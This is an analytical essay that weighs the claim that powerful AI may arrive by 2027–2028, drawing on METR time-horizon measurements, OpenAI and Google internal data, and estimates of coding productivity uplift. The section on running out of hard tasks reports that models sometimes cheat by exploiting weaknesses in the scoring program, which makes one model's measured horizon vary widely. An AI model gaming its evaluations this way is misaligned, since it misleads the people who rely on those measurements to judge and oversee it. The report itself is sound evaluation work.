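# Is powerful AI one to two years away? Judging the argument from automated coding, new mathematics and faster AI research

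## What the claim says and what would make it true

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of fast copies. In January 2026 he wrote that such a system might be only one to two years away, or between January 2027 and January 2028, but that it could also take considerably longer. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Amodei drew his evidence largely from inside the industry. He wrote that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, starting to make progress on open problems in mathematics, and speeding up the development of its successors. One can accept all of this and still doubt the date, because the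 date depends on several further steps.

### The definition

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, lists six properties of "powerful AI". He chose that term because he dislikes the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch.
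- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and it does all this with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
- It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and goes off to do them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
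- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate the way people do.

Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is a high bar, mainly because of its requirements about work. A system that proved famous theorems but lost track of a project in its second week would not meet it. Neither would a brilliant model that was too expensive to run in large numbers, since running millions of copies requires an enormous stock of chips. Amodei said that number matched the computing clusters he expected by about 2027.

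The definition doesn't require economic effects or scientific discoveries. Amodei expects many of the economic effects to come a few years after the technology itself, so powerful AI could exist in a datacenter while most offices worked much as before. Slow cell growth and long clinical trials, which his 2024 essay discusses at length, would limit what powerful AI could achieve once it existed. They would delay its arrival only if it had to learn its skills from such slow experiments.

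### Some terms

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers increase it by using more or better chips, or by training for longer. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document the "scaling laws", the observation that models get predictably better as developers add compute and training tasks.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Programming suits this method well because a computer can score the code by checking whether it passes its tests.

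A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that any model can be tested on. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and change the files of a software project, run the program, look at the error messages and try again. Earlier systems only suggested a few lines of code for a programmer to paste in.

The distinction between a level of capability and its rate of improvement causes the most trouble. A benchmark score is a level, and the number of points the best score gains in a year is a rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model scores 50 on some general scale and powerful AI needs 80. No such scale exists, but the arithmetic shows the problem. At 15 points a year the wait is two years, and at 30 points a year it is one. If powerful AI needs 140, however, the wait is three years even at the doubled rate. "AI writes most of the code" describes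 a level, and "research now moves twice as fast" describes a rate. Estimating a date from them also requires knowing the level that powerful AI needs, which is the number people know least about.

### The argument of January 2026

Amodei repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Most of this long essay is about the risks of misuse, loss of control and unemployment. He argues for an early date in a few paragraphs, and says the question deserves its own essay. It is fairer to treat those paragraphs as a sketch than as a worked-out forecast.

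They contain two lines of reasoning, and the simpler one extends a trend. Amodei writes that three years earlier, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Now some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding to it, and models are "beginning to make progress" on unsolved mathematical problems. He reports similar rates of improvement in biology, finance and physics, but gives no figures. He concludes that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

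The second line of reasoning shortens "a few years" to one or two. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up the building of the next generation of AI, and that generation will speed up the one after it. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) put the share at 90% of the programming for the company's products, including its own AI. Amodei thinks that in one to two years, one generation of AI may be able to build the next by itself. Researchers call this kind of loop recursive self-improvement, though they disagree on how little human help there must be for the term to apply.

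Written out as steps, with the gaps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. AI does most of the software work at a leading AI company. This is an observation, and the company made it about itself.
2. AI solves problems that no person has solved. This is an observation too. The wording of January 2026 was cautious, and AI has produced much stronger mathematics since.
3. Laboratories therefore improve their AI faster. Whether progress has quickened is something one can measure. The "therefore" is an inference about the cause.
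4. Soon AI does AI research by itself. This is a prediction.
5. AI that excels in every field follows. This is also a prediction, and it needs the gains in coding and research to carry over to fields that look quite different.

The observation about software covers only writing code. In a footnote, Amodei warns that writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's whole job are "very different things", since engineers also test software, manage cloud computers, deal with installation and rework products. In another footnote, he mentions that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had done better than any applicant in the company's history on one of its engineering interviews. An employer can assume that a person who does very well in that interview will manage the rest of the job reasonably well, but somebody has to check whether a model can.

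New mathematics matters to the argument as evidence of what AI can do, since proving a theorem doesn't by itself make the next model arrive sooner. Powerful AI must, by definition, be able to solve problems that no person has solved, and doing so counts against the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. It is far less clear how well success in mathematics predicts success at a month of messy laboratory work.

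The argument depends mostly on the inference from AI-written code to faster research. In his own 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that an air force needs planes and pilots, and that more pilots don't help much if it is out of planes. AI research likewise needs code, compute for running experiments, and people with research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. AI-written code speeds research up a great deal if programming time was the scarce input, but if chips or good ideas were scarce, the engineers finish early and then wait for the experiments.

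Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Daniel Kokotajlo is executive director of AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In comments accompanying the group's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), he noted that benchmark scores had been rising faster since 2024. He found it very plausible that the cause was a large increase in reinforcement learning, which companies could not keep up at the same pace. That sort of acceleration fades, whereas one that comes from AI doing the research could grow. The argument therefore needs evidence both that progress has sped up and that AI is the reason.

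Amodei gives the same estimate, "1–2 years", for powerful AI and for AI that builds its successor unaided. If both estimates are right, either AI goes from building its successor unaided to genius in nearly every field almost immediately, or the ordinary trend leads to powerful AI without that step. He doesn't say which he expects.

He hedges more than most headlines about the essay suggest. He sees a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, and calls the continuation of the exponential "not certain". If January 2028 passes without powerful AI, that would not refute him, but it would count somewhat against the essay's confidence. The one outside measurement he cites alongside the date is also modest. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about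 four hours, succeeding half the time, while his definition of powerful AI requires completing tasks that take days or weeks.

### Milestones and their dates

Forecasters now mostly ask when AI will reach milestones narrower than "AGI". The milestones that recur in the debate over Amodei's claim come from the AI Futures Project. They divide AI research into coding, which lets a company carry out experiments faster, and research taste, which helps it pick and interpret them. The plain versions in the table draw on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The stricter tests come from the 2025 model and use the company or the economy of that time as their baseline.

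| Milestone | In plain words | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's compute, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | With 1% of the company's compute, it matches the research taste of a staff whose every member is as good as the best one, and it is also an automated coder |
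| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Powerful AI | Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | None; the six properties above |

The tests for the coder and the researcher compare AI alone with people alone. A company could have an automated coder and still get more done by keeping its engineers, so the definition doesn't require that they be replaced. A high share of AI-written code doesn't prove that a company has an automated coder, since people may still be doing an essential part of the job.

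Each milestone more or less includes the ones above it in the table. The test for a superhuman AI researcher requires it to be an automated coder. Top-expert-dominating AI beats experts at virtually every cognitive task, which should include coding and AI research. Powerful AI has nearly the same abilities, plus the millions of copies and the speed. This last inclusion is less exact because Amodei wrote "most relevant fields" in one property and claimed superiority at everything a remote worker does in the next. Still, the order is clear enough that nobody can consistently expect, for example, powerful AI in 2027 and an automated coder in 2030.

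It is unclear how much time separates the milestones. In some simulations of the 2025 model, AI went from a superhuman AI researcher to far beyond the best humans within months. In others, the acceleration faded and further progress had to wait for more compute. Many forecasts end before AI far surpasses the best humans. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for instance, covers the time until AI can take over coding and AI research, but not what such AI would do next.

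Two people can agree on every fact and still give different years for powerful AI because they mean different things by it. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave chances from 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Two readers who accept the forecast at the cautious end of that range could give different answers when asked when AI will overtake us. One who is thinking of AI research would say 2027, and one who is thinking of all office work would say 2028 or later.

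The wording of the question alone can move the answer by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics about two events that sound almost identical. Their median answer was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for when machines could fully automate all human occupations. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people also mean different things when they state a timeline. Some mean when a system is built, others when it first has a large effect on the physical world, and others when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

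### Who is making the claim

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the systems whose progress he describes. Its shares began trading in November 2026. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (Tahiti Infos, 2026). Both claims are steps in the January argument, and both also give investors a reason to buy the stock.

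That doesn't make them false. People inside a laboratory see new models months before anyone else, and Amodei says his sense of the pace comes partly from watching the next few months' models being developed. He has also said things that don't fit a sales pitch. By September 2026 he was arguing for a slowdown that might provide "an extra year or two", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). But readers outside the company can't inspect what he has seen. METR sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The later sections therefore use evidence from outside the company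 where it exists, and treat Anthropic's own figures as testimony from an informed and interested party.

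## Measuring the length of software tasks that AI can complete

The four-hour figure that Amodei cited for Claude Opus 4.5 is a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 to get around a problem with ordinary benchmarks, whose percentage scores stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. The harder test that replaces a benchmark then starts a new scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that human working time puts easy and hard tests on the same scale. Amodei's definition of powerful AI also uses this unit.

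### How METR arrives at a number

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. One of the longest in the original collection took human experts almost 24 hours on average. They had to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, working from a 3,000-word specification.

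METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, usually giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which suits times that differ by large factors (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and put the typical number of human attempts per task at about four.

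The model then tries each task six times without human help. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR plots success against the logarithm of the human time and fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. At t = h, (t/h)^b equals 1, so the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals 0.8. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^b, so doubling the task length divides the odds by 2^b.

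These measurements don't take into account how long the AI works. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 implies

On the original tasks, METR put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. AXRP's podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the 50% figure as its example, giving it as "4 hours and 50 minutes". Putting t = 27 and p = 0.8 into the formula gives (27/289)^b = 1/4, so b = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58.

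That curve is flat, in that doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third. By the same formula, Opus 4.5 would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks, but it would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. An employer who gave it five-hour jobs would get about half of them back wrong, and would have to check the work to find out which ones.

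Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected in 2025 to the 50% success threshold and to using human time to measure difficulty (Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*). His objection to the threshold is a good one against treating a horizon as the length of job people can safely hand over, but it is weaker against using horizons to track progress. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. A model that succeeds half the time is also very useful where its work is easy to check, as it often is in programming.

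The two horizons haven't always moved together from one model to the next, though. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5, released three months later, doubled the 50% record but improved on the 80% record by only two minutes. Some of the difference may be noise. When Nguyen and Fithian gave all models the same slope, b, the curves predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes did on 11 of 12 metrics. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the apparent stall disappears. The stall didn't last in METR's own figures either, since its chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026.

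A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model can do will find it more dependable than the curve of success rate against task length implies. A flat curve arises partly because the time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI.

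### The series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figure and its interval for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours (2 h 17 min on the original tasks) |
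| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min on the original tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Journalists now mostly quote "about four months". These figures describe the same series and differ because they start at different points. The choice of starting point greatly affects extrapolations. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, a four-month doubling time by 8, and an 89-day doubling time by 17.

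The shorter windows capture a real change of pace around 2024, but they contain few models, and the uncertainty intervals for recent models are very wide. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate rose from three hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is two doublings in six months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 was five hours, the doubling time was about eight months, and if it was 66 hours, about six weeks.

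The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and, like Kokotajlo, attributed much of it to a temporary surge in reinforcement learning. Its author expected growth to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The most recent figures do not yet show that slowdown.

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had too few. The January revision had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised collection as nearly saturated, and when METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above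 16 hours were unreliable. The "at least 16 hours" reported for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and the longest measurements on the chart cannot show whether progress sped up again in the spring.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

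The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves because it depends on the ratios between models' horizons. If METR's human times are all double what they should be, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the ratios stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by using more skilled people on the harder tasks, but outsiders cannot test this without more data.

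Nguyen and Fithian found another complication when they compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time it takes people. Over most of the range, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but between two and 30 minutes the relation is almost flat. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls inside this flat stretch, which makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive than the chart suggests. The later gains lie above 30 minutes, so they are not affected. Doublings may also differ in difficulty at other lengths, including those no model has reached yet.

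Another problem is that models sometimes cheat, passing a task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts, and METR regarded none of these figures as robust. Counting a cheated attempt as a success raises the horizon by crediting the model with a task it didn't do, but the model might have been able to do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the horizon too low. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals a year and a half of progress.

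### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of it, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On this measure, the trend behind Amodei's argument had held up ten months after he made it. However, the lengths of the added tasks are largely estimates, because few people will spend several weeks on a task so that METR can time it.

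The update also includes more open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task close to its own researchers' daily work, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation requires research taste as well as coding, so the models' failure at it is directly relevant to whether AI can go from automating coding to automating research.

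### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR's standard tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. METR has always said that most work is not like this. It once rated its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend was similar for tidier and messier tasks within the range tested, but most real research falls outside that range.

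Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these limits justify dismissing the chart, and adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative sample of people. The sampling problem he describes mainly affects the horizon lengths, since ErnestScribbler's check suggests that a constant bias would not change the growth rate. The gap between tidy and real tasks is more serious. It could grow as models improve, because companies can use reinforcement learning to train them on exactly the kind of work that a program can score.

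METR (2025) tried to measure that gap using 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The AI did substantially worse when its work was judged as a whole than when it was judged by automatic tests alone. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

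Automatic tests can pass sloppy code, but they can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which can inflate their scores. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability.

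A model that does better on one set of tasks may still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, but none met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees.

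### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, has made the most detailed case that the chart misleads people about AI research. He read OpenAI's internal data as flat in September 2026 and extended the argument in November (Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*). He calculates that, on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR-style estimates for current models are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure.

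These ratios rely on extrapolation because Naam had no METR measurements for the newest models. He estimated their 80% horizons from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. The ratios also compare different kinds of human time. METR's people start each task without prior knowledge of the project, as a freelance contractor would, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows it. Naam notes that METR expected this alone to account for a gap of up to tenfold. If it accounts for the full tenfold, messiness, unclear requests and errors in the extrapolation would have to explain the remaining factor of three or four, which is still large.

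The underlying data come from two OpenAI publications. *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post in which OpenAI declared that it had an automated "research intern", covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose over the period, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The models METR tests get no such help, so OpenAI's measure is more lenient on this point.

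OpenAI's November update, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), used a revised method. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 29% for building environments for training and evaluating models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

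Whether this growth is slow depends heavily on the success rate used. METR's formula can turn each pair of percentages into a rough curve if the tasks are placed at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in the autumn, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie well below the range of the data. Still, the estimates suggest that both sides can be right about the same company, because the agents have become much better at long tasks they used to fail but hardly more dependable on short ones. The growth at 50% matters more if researchers can check the agents' work quickly, but for a system that must run for weeks unchecked, the slow growth at 80% matters more and Naam's pessimism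 has more force.

One bias in the OpenAI data works against Naam. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. If researchers delegate harder tasks over time, the success rate can stay flat even while the agents are getting better fast. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a four-hour task can be routine or very hard. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't be used to measure growth. Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, whose claim is the one at issue, because it has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI or Google.

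## Checking whether AI-written code makes work faster

Anthropic's publications about its own engineering mostly concern the volume of code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Google put the AI-written share of its new code at 75% in April 2026. These shares don't measure how much more the engineers get done, and the gains that researchers have measured are much smaller than the shares suggest.

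### What the shares count

Merging code means adding it to the shared version of a program. A programmer usually proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it first. Counting merged code is better than counting everything a model produces, because it excludes what the engineers threw away. But a line that sets the colour of a button counts as much as a line that fixes a subtle error in a training run, and the count omits the work of deciding what to build or working out what an experiment means.

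The companies do this counting themselves, by their own rules. Anthropic's 90% figures for January and September may not count the same thing as the 80% for May, so the three figures are not reliable evidence of a trend. Outsiders can count only AI use that leaves a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share must be higher, since developers often submit an agent's work under their own names.

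Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times everything they merged per day in 2024. That increase is hard to believe, because The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that one engineer there had not written a line in five months. Either Claude's real share was closer to 90% or Anthropic counts some of Claude's code as written by people.

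Even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers wouldn't necessarily get ten times as much done. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which disputed an earlier version of Anthropic's claim, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

### Amdahl's law, and what people do with the time they save

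Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and it applies equally well to a working week. If a task takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the whole job becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the whole job would be only 1.67 times faster. Making the other work 1.3 times faster as well as speeding up coding tenfold would make the whole job about 2 times faster, so once coding is fast, small gains elsewhere help more than any further gain in coding.

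The law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, which people don't do when part of it becomes cheap. They run an extra experiment, or build a tool they would have done without. How much this helps depends on how well additional code can stand in for other work, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so extra code alone is worthless. At high values, code can largely replace the other work. If the researcher divides the time as well as possible, the uplift (how many times more the researcher gets done) is

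U = [p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes s^p. For the same researcher, with 40% coding and a tenfold speed-up, it gives:

| σ | Share of time then spent coding | Code output | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1.6 times | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4.4 times | 1.9 |
| 1 | 40% | 10 times | 2.5 |
| 2 | 87% | 22 times | 4.6 |

So the same speed-up from the same tool can produce an uplift of 1.6 to 4.6, depending on a property of research that nobody has measured well.

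The change in the mix of work also makes it hard to measure uplift by asking people. For example, the researcher at σ = 1 now produces in a week code that would have taken four weeks to write by hand, plus the usual 0.6 weeks of other work. She can truthfully answer 4.6 weeks if asked how long that output would have taken without AI, and 1.56 times if asked how much faster she could now do one of her old weeks' work. Her real uplift is 2.5. The first answer is too high because she does much of the new work only now that it takes little time, and it isn't worth the time it would once have taken.

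### Timing developers and asking them

People also misjudge how long their work takes. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026), reporting on a later survey of AI use, puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points. The slowdown result is now out of date, since the models were of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation and the developers had less practice with such tools. The misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

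METR repeated the experiment with newer models and found that they do speed developers up. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also calls the method unreliable, because developers didn't want to give up AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up. If a developer has one task that AI would halve and another that it wouldn't affect, and she submits only the second, the trial records no gain. Many developers also run several agents at once. Someone who completes three tasks in parallel triples her output even if each takes as long as before. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than its raw data suggested, but it can't say by how much.

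Much of the evidence therefore comes from surveys. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with AI. This is close to the 4.6 that the researcher above could honestly report with a real uplift of 2.5, though nobody knows how Anthropic's staff arrived at their answers. In METR's survey, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup for the change in the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. METR also made a first check of respondents' public output and thought the highest estimates in particular were probably overstated. The same caution applies to the twelvefold productivity that some Anthropic staff have reported.

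### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the uplift without using opinions at all. In a July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026), he infers it from the eightfold rise in merged code. Others at METR disagree with him.

He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth what it used to be. At σ = 1 the share of time spent coding stays the same, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other values of σ give similar answers, unlike in the table above, because this time the code output is known and the coding speed-up isn't. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers move their time away from coding, and output can rise eightfold only if coding has become 23 times faster. That frees a lot of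 time for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), researchers spend 83% of their time on it, so a speed-up of 4.8 explains the output, and the uplift is 2.91.

The agreement is partly a coincidence of the number eight. Writing M for the rise in code output and β for the share of time spent coding before AI, the change in the logarithm of the uplift per unit of σ, near σ = 1, is approximately

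β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when M = e² (since ln M = 2), or about 7.4. Eight is close enough to that value that σ hardly matters.

Kwa also argues against a strict bottleneck. If half the work is not coding and AI can't speed it up, eliminating coding time would only double the time available for the other work. If more code can't substitute for any of that work (σ = 0), nobody would want more than twice the old amount of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. This is a valid objection to applying Amdahl's law mechanically, but it depends on people writing only code that is worth their time.

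The algebra is sound, but the assumptions are doubtful. Kwa chose 50% for coding because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. At 40% the uplift falls to 2.3, and at one third it is exactly 2, the cube root of 8. Anthropic's figure for the "typical engineer" is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could raise it considerably.

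Lines written with AI may also not be equivalent to lines written without it. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, Kwa's rough central value, gives 4.4. If AI also speeds up important code less than unimportant code, his model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa replies that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. Wordiness can't explain much of that later rise unless newer models are much wordier than older ones, and he has seen no sign of this.

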